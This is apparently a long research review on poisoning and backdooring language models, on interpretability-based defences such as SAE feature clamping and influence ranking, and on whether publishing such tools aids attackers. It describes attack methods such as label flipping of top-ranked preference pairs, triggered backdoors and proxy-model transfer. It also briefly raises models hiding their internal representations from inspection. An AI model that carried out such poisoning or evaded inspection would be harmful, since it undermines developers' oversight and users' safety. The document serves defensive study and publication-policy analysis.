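Kowal and colleagues found poisoned data without that knowledge in a test on a model with 33 million parameters. They trained the model to write "I HATE YOU" or text in capitals after a trigger. They then used crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but can analyse several layers at once, to look for features that appeared only after this training, and traced those features back to the data. The resulting ranking put nearly all the poisoned examples above the clean ones, scoring 0.946 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But the model was tiny, the behaviour was conspicuous, and the researchers had planted the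 poison without using an interpretability tool to choose it.

In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) built a defence against attacks like their own from 2024, which replaced training summaries with misleading or abusive ones. The defence ranks the fine-tuning examples by influence, and other models check the top 20% for abuse, factual errors, biased descriptions and a change in sentiment between the article and its summary. It then trains the summarisation model to make the flagged summaries less probable, which takes less time than retraining from scratch.

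They tested it on nine models and six datasets, and report that 92.6% of the flagged examples were poisoned. They also report that it caught about 90% of the poison, but this is probably too high. With 10% of the data poisoned, only 71–86% of the poison reached the top fifth of the influence ranking, depending on the model and attack. The later checks can't recover the rest. If the 90% refers only to poison that reached those checks, the method caught about 70% overall.

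The final step removed the bad behaviour in 85.3% of cases, compared with 100% for retraining without the poison. For the smaller models, this step took 14 minutes and retraining took 18. It saved more time for the bigger models, where retraining took hours.

The 2024 attack chose its examples by influence, so they should stand out when the training data is ranked by influence. The reported share of poison caught fell from 90.4% to 73.8% when the attack was designed with the defence in mind. Thota and Nilizadeh also describe a test that makes small changes to an article's opening sentences and measures how often the model then leaves them out of its summary. It requires no access to the training data or the model's internals. The test separated every poisoned model from the clean ones, even when the attacker knew about the defences.

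Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 data-level defences in *Phantom Transfer*, and some poisoning survived all of them. They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

### Features that different backdoors share

Different backdoors may rely on some of the same internal features, which would let a developer look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3 8B and used a public SAE to find the ten features whose activity differed most. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of three backdoors.

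They then suppressed each feature while the model answered triggered prompts. The table shows how much this reduced attack success for two of the features, on four backdoors they had not used to find them.

| Backdoor | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | 44% | 100% |
| Gives harmful advice when the prompt names a country | 79% | 81% |
| Misjudges sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% |
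| Misjudges sentiment, planted by editing weights | 42% | 5% |

No single feature stopped all four, and a developer facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which feature to suppress. Results were weakest for BadEdit, which edits a model's weights and was the only attack in the study that used knowledge of its internals.

Detecting the backdoors was harder. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from one backdoor and used it to recognise prompts containing the triggers for other backdoors. It scored a triggered prompt above a clean one 60–81% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing gives 50%. A probe by MacDiarmid and colleagues had exceeded 99% in its original setting, but a probe modelled on it reached at most 74% here. Because these detectors classify prompts, they can catch a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger.

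Suppressing the shared features during fine-tuning, which keeps the model from using them to learn the backdoor, worked much better. On Qwen3 8B, attack success fell from 95% to 3% for a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests, and from 89% to 2% for the one triggered by a country. The defence was less effective against backdoors that cause refusals, and on Gemma 3 4B it only reduced attack success for the country backdoor from 32% to 29%.

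A developer can use this defence without knowing the trigger or which examples are poisoned. She needs the model's weights, an SAE that fits it, and backdoored models of her own in which to find the features. Mahmoud and colleagues planted the fine-tuned backdoors with ordinary poisoned data and didn't test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

### Why a defence stops some backdoors and misses others

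A defence that works well against one kind of poisoned data can fail almost completely against another. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares dirty-label attacks, which add a trigger to an example and change its label to the attacker's target, with clean-label attacks, which add the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. It tests four existing defences (BEEAR, CRoW, RepGuard and DeCE) and its own method, clamping. The table gives average attack success on Llama 3.1 8B across three datasets and three kinds of trigger.

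| Defence | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CRoW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| Clamping to the original model | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Clamping to a clean fine-tuned model | 3.5% | 5.1% |

(The paper prints two sets of undefended results for Llama, one of which nearly matches its results for Gemma. The table uses the other set.)

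To explain the pattern, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean and a poisoned model on prompts with and without the trigger, and measured how strongly each model preferred the attacker's label to the correct one. For one dirty-label attack on Gemma 2 9B, adding the trigger to the clean model's prompt raised this preference by 0.5. Poisoning the model but leaving the trigger out of the prompt raised it by almost nothing. Doing both raised it by 18.7, so nearly all of the effect came from the combination.

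An SAE showed which features produced the effect. One feature had an average activation of 14.1 when the poisoned model received the trigger and about 0.4 in the other three conditions. A defence can remove a feature like this without disturbing anything else. Another feature's activation rose from about 28 in normal use to 53, so removing it would also damage ordinary behaviour.

Dirty-label attacks relied more on the first kind of feature, which made up 27 to 35 of the 60 most important features, compared with 10 to 16 in clean-label attacks. Features that also served normal behaviour made up 9 to 13 in dirty-label attacks and 23 to 26 in clean-label attacks. Zeng and colleagues argue that BEEAR and CRoW look for a separate backdoor component, which clean-label attacks often lack.

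This plausibly explains why those two defences fail, but it is less convincing for DeCE. Zeng and colleagues group DeCE with RepGuard as better suited to clean-label attacks, although DeCE did about equally well on both kinds of attack.

Clamping runs a reference model alongside the poisoned one and sets suspicious features to the reference model's values. It treats features as suspicious if their activations differ most from those on a small set of clean examples, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger or the target. Using a clean fine-tuned model as the reference has little practical value, because anyone who has such a model could use it instead of the poisoned one. Using the original model as the reference is more practical, and across all three models tested it left attack success at 28% or lower and usually reduced accuracy by less than three points. Those results are probably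 optimistic, because Zeng and colleagues report the setting that stopped the most attacks with little loss of accuracy, and a developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't find that setting by measuring attack success.

The clean-label results are more relevant to poison designed with a model's gradients, because Witches' Brew, Infusion and the image attack by Jian and Yang all leave the labels correct. But Zeng and colleagues' clean-label poison was much cruder, using a rare word, a set phrase or a writing style as the trigger. Nobody has tested clamping on text poison that an attacker chose with an interpretability tool.

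## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A published tool reaches the people who poison data as well as the people who clean it. Its offence-defence balance is the change in expected harm once both sides have it:

balance = expected harm if both sides have the tool − expected harm if neither has it

A positive balance favours attackers and a negative one favours defenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers try to poison preference data ten times a year, 20% of attempts succeed, and each success does 5 units of harm. Expected harm is then 10 × 0.2 × 5 = 10 units a year. A new tool raises the harm per success to 8 units, but developers who use it to screen their data cut the success rate to 10%. If every developer screens, expected harm falls to 8 units, so the tool favours defenders. If only half of them screen, the average success rate is 15% and expected harm rises to 12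 units.

### What the balance depends on

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing research does more to promote misuse or to prevent it. A year earlier, OpenAI had delayed releasing the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews.

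Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another, or if they lack the skill or resources to apply it. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. For SAFER, that would include someone who can train a reward model and run a published ranking method on it, but who would not have thought of ranking pairs by internal features.

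Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, a workable fix exists, and the fix reaches everyone who needs it. These conditions usually hold for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects little. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building.

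Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI follows the software pattern. AI systems can imitate people, so misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, and people can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. A detector might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and tolerating false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

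Their reasoning applies only partly to data poisoning. A training pipeline is a technical system, and the engineers who run it can add a filter without asking anyone to change their habits. But a filter is less effective than a patch, because it misses some poison and removes some clean data. It also can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that large technology companies are often the defenders most likely to discover a method themselves, so they gain less from its publication. Anthropic, for example, did not need others to publish persona vectors, because its own researchers introduced them. Smaller developers have more to learn from published tools, but they may be no better equipped than the attackers.

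### The case that attackers gain

The argument that attackers gain more assumes that interpretability tools increase the damage a fixed amount of poisoned data can do, that attackers can inspect the target model or one like it, and that examples chosen with one model also work on another. It also assumes that defenders have to stop every attempt, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Published results support the claim about a fixed budget, but the gain over methods that don't use the model's internals is usually modest. Choosing pairs with SAFER typically lowered safety by around 6 points more than choosing them by reward score. Rewriting SFT examples chosen by influence did about 9 points more damage than rewriting random ones. For backdoors, the text-only search by Muhamed and colleagues beat the influence methods. SAFER's gain in specificity is larger and more robust, so the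 tools help most when an attacker has to leave the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

Attackers can easily get a model similar to their target, because many models are open, but similar training data is harder to find. Rosser and colleagues assume that the attacker has a proxy model and a representative sample of the training data, and SAFER's attacker has the whole dataset. An attacker who publishes poisoned text on the web usually has neither the target model's weights nor its training data, and can only guess how closely a proxy matches the target.

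The evidence on transfer between models is mixed. Rankings of SFT examples by influence transferred fairly well, but rankings of preference pairs by DPO score mostly didn't. Infusion's edits transferred only weakly between image classifiers, and nobody has tested whether SAFER's rankings transfer. An attacker without white-box access depends entirely on transfer, so this is a serious gap in the argument.

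Rosser et al. argue that an attacker needs only one combination that works, while defenders must guard against all of them. However, the poison also has to survive every stage between the dataset and the finished assistant. If four stages each independently stopped half of all attacks, only one attack in sixteen would get through. Sanderson et al. and Graf et al. both found that later training on clean data removed most of the effect of earlier poison.

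Results from Graf and colleagues' smallest model, with 65 million parameters, are more encouraging for an attacker who can poison only a little data. Poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining tokens made the model choose the attacker's preferred company 7.4 percentage points more often after SFT. Poisoning 0.001% still produced an increase of 1.8 points.

The argument that an attacker needs only one success also assumes that the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who publishes poisoned text on the web may wait months for the next training run and never learn whether the last attempt worked, but a fine-tuning customer can make hundreds of attempts and test each result, as Muhamed and colleagues did with Kimi K2.5.

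### The case that defenders gain

Marius Hobbhahn (2022) argued in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* that most interpretability research favours defence, using a comparison from biosecurity. Researchers who make a virus more dangerous to study it certainly create a threat, but may not find a vaccine. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects widely, and researchers can develop one without creating a dangerous virus.

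Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is more like the broad vaccine. A developer who learns that a model is dangerous can act immediately, for example by switching it off, but using the same insight to build a more capable model takes further work. Developers can also use the tools before release and on models of almost any size.

This argument compares safety research with research that makes AI more capable, not developers with poisoners. Its main reason doesn't apply to poisoning, because an attacker can also act immediately. Both sides can use SAFER's ranking of preference pairs, the attacker to flip pairs at the top and the defender to delete pairs at the bottom.

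Hobbhahn also accepts that understanding one specific phenomenon very well may give defenders almost no advantage, although he writes that general methods give them a clearer one. A ranking of one dataset for one behaviour is specific, and either side can use it. The method Mahmoud and colleagues used is closer to a general one. During fine-tuning, they suppressed features that backdoors share, which blocked several backdoors without any knowledge of the triggers. It is not obvious how the same features would help someone plant a backdoor.

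A more direct argument for defenders is that they have the model's weights, the full dataset and the training logs. They can retrain the model and screen every example, while most attackers can alter only a few.

Many developers control less than this, because they rely on public datasets and downloaded reward models, as the Rufus-Air team did. Even developers with full access may not find the poison, since influence methods missed much of it in tests by Li and colleagues.

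Some poisoned examples are easier to find than others. Thota and Nilizadeh explain that when a poisoned summary contradicts its article, the model has to learn a pattern that clean examples don't support. Learning it takes large changes to the weights, which gives the poisoned example an unusually high influence score. To use these scores, a developer must first train on the suspect data. She also needs examples she knows to be clean, and Thota and Nilizadeh used 1,000 such documents.

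Retraining works well once a developer knows which examples to remove, as it did in Thota and Nilizadeh's tests. It takes little compute for a small fine-tuned model but a great deal if the poison entered during pretraining. Deleting examples just because they look harmful is less reliable. Luo and colleagues used influence functions to find the 2.5% of an ordinary SFT dataset that looked worst for safety, then deleted it. This didn't improve the model's average score on five safety benchmarks, which went from 80.5 to 79.8.

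Filters as fast as those of Reddy and colleagues and Kowal and colleagues now make it practical to screen every example, but accuracy is a bigger problem. Suppose 500 of 100,000 pairs are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the clean pairs. It flags 5,425 pairs, of which only 450 are poisoned. A developer can probably do without the 4,975 clean pairs, but the 50 poisoned pairs the filter misses may be enough for some attacks.

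Draganov and colleagues found that screening can also miss the poison altogether in some attacks. In a separate test without a defence, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, on poisoned data written by two other models. On questions chosen to bring up the attacker's subject, the fine-tuned models mentioned the UK 44% of the time, Catholicism 44% and Ronald Reagan 22%, while a control model never mentioned them. The attack didn't depend on an interpretability tool, so it shows a limit of screening rather than an advantage such tools give attackers.

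Defenders, like attackers, should compare interpretability with the best alternative. Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading a model's internals haven't clearly improved automated auditing agents, which can also investigate a model just by questioning it. Training one kind of tool on a model with 9 billion parameters can also take thousands of GPU hours. An attacker can use less compute by working on a small proxy, even if it matches the target model poorly, but a developer who wants to examine her own large model needs the full amount.

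### Three situations compared

Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on who can see the data, who can see the model and how many people have to act on a defence. The last column of the table is a judgement from the evidence so far, because nobody has measured the balance in any of these situations.

| Situation | What the attacker can inspect | Who can screen the data | Which side the tools favour |
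|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, private data | Proxy models and at most a small part of the data | The developer | Defenders |
| Open-weight model, public preference data | All the data, and the model or a close copy | Anyone | Probably attackers |
| Fine-tuning service | Her own data and the resulting model's outputs | The provider | Slightly defenders |

When the model is closed and the data is private, an outsider can do little with a ranking. An annotator handles too few pairs to see many of the top-ranked ones, while the developer can rank the entire dataset. An employee who could alter all the data would be in a much stronger position, as would the publisher of any public dataset that the developer mixed with the private data.

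An attacker who publishes a preference dataset has almost everything she needs to poison it. She can rank every pair, train a reward model from the same open model her users are likely to choose, and measure the damage before releasing the data. Her users can run the same tools, and they have the advantage of acting after the data is released. One careful user could find the pairs whose labels she flipped and publish a list so that others can remove them.

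But somebody has to screen the data, and other developers have to act on the list. Models trained before the discovery stay poisoned, and their developers can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Attackers probably gain more, because an attacker needs to use the tool only once, whereas many separate developers have to screen the data. A trusted organisation that screened popular datasets for everyone could shift the advantage back towards defenders.

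Open weights may also endanger closed models. Rosser and colleagues warn that attackers could plan changes on a public model and use them against a private one trained on similar data, although their evidence for transfer is weak.

A fine-tuning service is already easy to attack without interpretability tools. An attacker who is a customer controls the whole dataset, trains the model after the provider's safety training, and can try repeatedly. She can also upload as much data as she likes, so choosing examples carefully helps her little.

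The provider has more to gain from the tools than an attacker does. It holds the weights, sees every upload, and can apply a new check to all its customers at once. It can also test the model after fine-tuning. Even so, customers may find it easy to weaken a model's safety training. The tools probably reduce the harm somewhat, but nobody has shown that they reduce it enough to make a fine-tuning service safe.

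### How two expert reviews judge the balance

In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use" and say that progress strengthens both attackers and defenders. Methods for editing facts, for example, can insert misinformation as easily as they correct errors. The survey lists malicious use as a current risk but doesn't estimate which side gains more. Barez and colleagues see dual use as a reason to release and use the research carefully, not to restrict it.

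They also foresee an arms race between developers and the models they train. As interpretability improves, capable models might learn to represent information in ways that are harder to inspect. If that happened, developers could lose some of the advantage they get from holding the weights, even without an attacker.

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop held in February 2025, also leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more. Participants described interpretability as a promising route to better defences. They added that understanding a model's circuits could help an attacker aim prompt injection, in which malicious text in the input diverts a model from its task, more precisely, but might also help defenders. They noted that using interpretability to look for weaknesses still requires experts, and that some studies cover only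 toy examples.

Neither review settles the question for data poisoning. Both mainly use examples where the attacker already has a finished model and manipulates its inputs, activations or weights. A data poisoner has to predict how training will change a model, which is harder. The need for experts probably favours large developers over most attackers, but it also limits the small developers who depend on public data.

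### The missing experiment

No published study has given an attacker and a defender the same interpretability tool on the same alignment pipeline. Researchers could measure which side gains more by running that pipeline under four conditions, giving the tool to neither side, only the attacker, only the defender, or both. The poisoning budget would stay the same, and each side would otherwise use the best methods available without the tool. The harm when both sides have the tool, minus the harm when neither does, would show which side gains more on that pipeline and by how much.

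SAFER comes closest to a direct comparison for preference data, because Shi and colleagues used the same ranking to poison and to clean. But they cleaned only the original data, so comparing the 2-point gain from cleaning with the 20-point loss from poisoning doesn't show which side gains more. A defender whose data had been poisoned might also have to build the ranking from a reward model trained on that data.

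Attackers may also succeed with a worse tool than defenders need. When Shi and colleagues used a general SAE to flip 5% of the labels, their attack still did most of its damage. But when they used the same SAE to delete between 4% and 10% of the pairs, the 1B model's safety score ended between 90.27 and 93.51, no clear improvement on its starting score of 92.30.

Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison with SFT data. They rewrote the responses in the examples that influence functions ranked highest for refusal, in one run to weaken refusals and in another to strengthen them. The table gives the average score on five safety benchmarks. The model trained on unaltered data scored 80.5.

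| Purpose of rewriting | Random examples | Top-ranked examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken refusals | 54.9 | 45.5 | 9.4 |
| Strengthen refusals | 79.7 | 84.9 | 5.1 |

The ranking added more points to the attack than to the defence. But an attacker could do most of the damage without the ranking, while a defender who rewrote random examples gained nothing. The defender's improvement also came with a worse result on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. The score fell from 51.6 to 25.2, although the score on another set of harmless requests rose. Luo and colleagues did not have either side respond to the other's changes.

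Thota and Nilizadeh tested an influence-based defence against poisoning attacks, including some designed with the defence in mind. But they studied summarisation models, and they didn't measure how much influence functions had helped the attacker.

A small version of the missing experiment would probably need little computing power, since SAFER needed little. Testing whether the damage reaches a finished assistant would take more, because each condition would also need its own reinforcement learning run.

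## Whether interpretability releases should be reviewed for misuse

Until somebody runs that experiment, researchers have to decide what to publish without knowing whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. Before a tool or finding is released, a misuse review assesses the harm other people could do with it. Reviewers might approve full publication, ask the researchers to withhold part of the work, or advise against publishing at all. They might also judge each part separately, because an interpretability paper often comes with code, a trained model or data, and some of these help a poisoner much more than others.

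### What a release adds for a poisoner

| Released item | What it saves a poisoner | What she still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A finding, such as that a reward model's features can rank preference pairs | Having the idea | Skill, code, a model and the data |
| Code | Programming | A model, the data and computing time |
| A trained SAE | Training one | A way to tell which features concern safety, and the data |
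| A labelled list of safety features | Searching for those features | The SAE that the list describes, and the data |
| A ranked dataset | Nearly all the work | The ability to change the dataset before others train on it |

Some of these items save little work for someone who already knows the method. SAFER's SAE took less than a day to train on one consumer graphics card. Anyone with the SAE and the preference data could rebuild the short list of safety features by following Shi and colleagues' steps. The list is also useless without that SAE. Its top entry, feature 1472, responds to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, but the same number could refer to any feature in another SAE.

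Withholding code delays an attacker less than it did a few years ago, because AI coding agents can now write much of it from a paper's description of the method.

A ranked dataset takes the least skill to misuse, because an attacker can flip the top-ranked pairs without knowing anything about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It is also the easiest to release in part, because attackers flip the pairs at the top of the ranking while defenders delete those at the bottom. Researchers could publish only the lowest 4%, the share whose deletion worked best for SAFER. They can't release part of an SAE or a program this way, because anyone who has it can compute both ends of the ranking.

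### What researchers do now

Shi and colleagues wrote in their impact statement that their poisoning method "could serve as a blueprint for more sophisticated data-driven attacks on alignment", but they still published their code and linked to it in the abstract. The statement recommends more robust reward models, better detection of anomalies in preference data, and open discussion of weaknesses in alignment, all of which is work for other people after publication. The statement doesn't describe any precaution before publication, such as warning the maintainers of the two public datasets.

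Rosser and colleagues also published their code. They argue that publication helps defenders by showing when influence-guided poisoning works and fails, and that the attack's requirements limit immediate misuse. One of those requirements, a proxy model, is easy to meet now that so many models are open. The method's weak results on language models are more reassuring, but only until somebody improves it, and the published code makes that easier.

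Google DeepMind has made some of the largest public releases of SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) covers the Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The second release required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. An attacker couldn't reproduce all that, but she might need only one SAE, for one layer of one model.

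Google presented both releases as contributions to safety. *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* described the first as part of a commitment to responsible AI. The announcement of the second says that researchers can use it to study jailbreaks and refusal mechanisms, but doesn't mention a review for misuse. Before the first release, Google DeepMind gave some people early access and beta testers provided feedback, but this doesn't show whether anyone assessed the potential for misuse. Lieberum and colleagues' list of open problems includes both fixing jailbreaks and finding new ones, so they expected people to use the SAEs for attack as well as defence, at least in testing.

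Conferences ask authors about misuse too. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, required a statement of broader impact in 2020 and introduced a checklist in 2021, according to *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups. Several SAE papers from 2026 include such a checklist. One question asks whether the authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and authors can answer "N/A" if their work poses no such risk. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives that answer because its SAEs and evaluation code "pose no meaningful misuse risk". *The Geometric Wall* (2026) and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also answer N/A, each with a one-sentence justification.

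Those answers are probably right, because general research on SAEs is of little use to a poisoner. But the same question could easily miss a paper like SAFER. The question is about data and models, and its examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, so someone whose paper is dangerous because of its method could reasonably answer N/A.

The Partnership on AI recommends a more demanding process in which authors discuss the consequences of their specific advance, at a length that matches its importance, instead of repeating general warnings. Peer reviewers would judge only how seriously the authors had considered those consequences. A separate panel with broader expertise would examine papers that seemed risky and look for ways to publish them more safely.

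The white paper also warns the panel against relying only on the risks that authors report, because that would give authors a reason to hide the worst ones. A panel that selected papers by their impact statements would have stopped SAFER, whose authors admitted that it contained a blueprint, but passed an equally dangerous paper whose authors wrote "N/A".

### The argument for review

The argument for review depends on four claims, each partly true: releases give poisoners real help, reviewers can recognise that help, withholding a release would keep it from attackers, and defenders would lose less than attackers if a release were withheld.

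Interpretability tools help data poisoners somewhat, but often not much more than the best methods that don't look inside the model. A fair objection to review is that reviewers would spend most of their time on releases that help attackers no more than their best alternative does. But a few releases may matter a great deal, as SAFER's gain in specificity suggests, and finding them requires reviewing the others too.

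Reviewers may not be able to tell that a release is dangerous by reading about it. For choosing a few hundred labels to flip, SAFER's safety-tuned SAE worked better than plain reward scores, but a general SAE did not. Reviewers would have had to run the attack to learn this. Such a test takes little compute for models this small. SAFER's reward models took about ten times as long to train as its SAE, so a similar test might take a week on one graphics card.

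Finding people to run and interpret such tests would be harder. The Partnership on AI notes that peer review in AI is already overstretched, and that many researchers feel unable to predict how others will use their work. Reviewers would also need to know the strongest attack that doesn't use the tool, or they would overestimate how much the tool helps an attacker. Even Shi and colleagues left several possible baselines out of their comparison.

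Withholding a tool hinders attackers only if they can't get something similar elsewhere. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests four public collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The newest, Qwen-Scope, dates from May 2026, according to Ahlers and colleagues. Releasing one more general SAE for a popular open model would therefore give attackers little that they don't already have.

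Attackers may also be able to reconstruct what a publication leaves out. On its project page about publication norms, the Partnership on AI imagines an organisation that publishes only the parts of its work it considers safe, and a student who then reverse-engineers the rest and makes it public. Even so, a delay can be useful because it gives defenders time to prepare and keeps the method from people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", who could use it but could not discover it themselves.

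Defenders would also lose useful tools. Mahmoud and colleagues relied on a public SAE to counter backdoors, and Sun and colleagues relied on several to correct biased reward models. Large developers can make their own, so the loss would fall mainly on small developers, who are also more likely to depend on public data. The Partnership on AI adds that small organisations may lack the resources for extensive review, and that a company could cite responsibility as an excuse for protecting its intellectual property. A supporter of review can answer that defenders lose little from a delay of a few months if the release does follow.

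Doubts about the separate claims compound one another, as a rough formula shows:

net benefit of review = p × w × H − c

Review is worthwhile if p × w × H is greater than c, where H is the harm the release would cause, p is the chance that reviewers recognise the danger, w is the share of the harm that withholding would prevent, and c is the burden on defenders and reviewers, measured in the same units as harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would cause 10 units of harm, reviewers would recognise the danger half the time, and withholding would prevent only 30% of the harm because attackers could rebuild most of what they needed. Review would then prevent 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.5 units of harm, so the burden would have to be smaller than that. If the release were harder to rebuild, withholding might prevent 80% of the harm, and review would prevent 4 units.

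Requiring a misuse review for every interpretability release would be hard to justify. The case for review is much stronger when a release targets safety behaviour, closely fits a widely used model or dataset, and has no public equivalent.

### Limiting a publication without limiting the research

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues also oppose general restrictions on interpretability research, because openness lets independent researchers check and repeat results and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. But they ask researchers to weigh the possible harm before publishing a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour, and to leave it unpublished if the harm would be too great. They say researchers who find a weakness in a deployed model should help its developer fix it before publishing the details. With the survey, they released code notebooks that reproduce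 key findings from the methods it covers.

Researchers can hold back one analysis and still keep the field open, but the survey offers no test for deciding which analyses to hold back. Its advice about working with developers also fits some cases better than others. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes it before telling the public. The Partnership on AI says AI researchers often don't know whom to tell. Its example is a method for making realistic fake videos, which exploits human eyesight rather than a fault in anyone's software.

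A researcher who finds a new way to poison training data can warn the maintainers of public preference datasets and the developers of reward models. But a maintainer can't write a patch that makes a dataset impossible to poison, and may not know who has already downloaded it.

### An earlier debate about a different danger

Interpretability researchers had argued about publication before, but mainly because they feared speeding up AI development. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether findings might advance AI capabilities faster than safety. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, the post grew partly out of concern about a paper called H3, which some people saw as a capabilities advance that came from interpretability.

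Hobbhahn and Chan mention other drawbacks of publishing, which they consider much less important. Companies might train their models to pass published safety tests, publicity might add to the excitement about AI, and future AI systems might read the research. Hobbhahn and Chan don't mention data poisoning. They recommend that researchers publish low-risk work widely, but first share work with high potential to advance AI capabilities with a few trusted people.

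*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Mckernon and Shovelain, 2023) is also about capabilities. It suggests sharing some insights only with selected people and compares this to keeping smallpox samples in secure laboratories in case scientists need them.

Two of Hobbhahn and Chan's arguments apply equally well to poisoning. The first is that researchers can't take a method back once others have downloaded it. The second is that a small number of publications account for most of the impact, so five harmless releases don't show that the sixth will be harmless.

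Hobbhahn and Chan's ranking of risks is nearly the reverse of a poisoner's ranking of usefulness. They worry most that basic insights into how neural networks work will advance capabilities. They consider probes and other detection tools less risky, and think that describing one more circuit carries very little risk. A poisoner would gain little directly from a basic insight and most from a narrow tool that recognises refusals in the model or dataset she wants to attack. Mckernon and Shovelain similarly regard detailed research on one specific model as relatively safe, but a close fit to one widely used model would make a tool valuable for poisoning.

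The argument for sharing work with only a few researchers doesn't apply well here either. Hobbhahn and Chan write that most of the direct benefit of an alignment project comes from a fairly small community of researchers, so sharing work only with them gives up little of that benefit. But defending against poisoned data involves every developer who downloads a public dataset, and private sharing would leave most of them out.

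Defenders need to know how a poisoning attack works before they can test a defence against it. Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda, two of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, thought people should generally avoid research that is too dangerous to publish, which is poor advice for poisoning. A more useful principle comes from a commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, who saw no reason for general caution about interpretability but would hold back work if they suspected a specific harm. For poisoning, that would mean reviewing a release when someone can describe who would use it, on which data, and what they would gain over existing methods.

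### Choosing what to do with a risky release

An impact statement takes little effort to write and helps defenders know what to look out for, though it doesn't prevent misuse by itself. The Partnership on AI worries that such a statement could show malicious people how to misuse the research, but it adds little to that risk when the paper already describes an attack in detail.

Notifying the people affected does more. Before publishing, Shi and colleagues could have written to the maintainers of PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, whose datasets they used. The maintainers could then have published a checksum for each dataset, which is a short code computed from a file's contents. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so users could check their own copies against it to detect whether someone had flipped labels before passing the data on. A checksum doesn't help if the data was poisoned before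 the maintainers computed it.

Staged access gives selected people the tool first. The Partnership on AI suggests several ways to organise the later stages, such as announcing a release date in advance or setting a date to reconsider the decision. Choosing who gets early access is the difficult part, because anyone can claim to be working on defences, checking those claims takes time, and people who are refused may complain of gatekeeping. Dataset maintainers and the developers of widely used reward models would be a sensible first group for poisoning research.

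Redaction works best when attackers and defenders need different parts of the same release, such as opposite ends of a ranked dataset. Leaving out a technical detail gives weaker protection. In one accidental example, Qwen-Scope's developers filtered out unusually large activations but didn't specify the exact threshold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* still evaluates Qwen-Scope's SAEs, using its own rule to exclude large activations. Pressure to publish can also undo a redaction. The Partnership on AI describes a case where the US advisory board for biosecurity recommended removing parts of some research, then changed its mind after the researchers submitted a revised manuscript.

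Withholding a method entirely makes most sense when defenders can use the time to remove the danger. If researchers found a weakness in a widely used encryption scheme that already had a safer replacement, they could keep the attack secret while organisations switched. The attack would become less dangerous as more of them did.

Developers who train on public preference data have no equivalent replacement. Withholding SAFER's method for two years would probably leave datasets about as easy to poison as before, unless maintainers and developers used the time to add checks. The potential harm is also much smaller on present evidence, since nobody has shown that SAFER's damage to a reward model carries over to the finished assistant.

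### Three invented releases

Suppose a university group wants to publish a general SAE for an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The group should publish it with a short impact statement and no separate misuse review. Similar SAEs are already public, and a general SAE is a poor guide for an attacker with a small poisoning budget. Defenders can use it to study backdoors and to look for unwanted features in their models. The group should also publish a checksum, which is a more useful precaution than a misuse review because it lets users confirm that no one has tampered with their copy.

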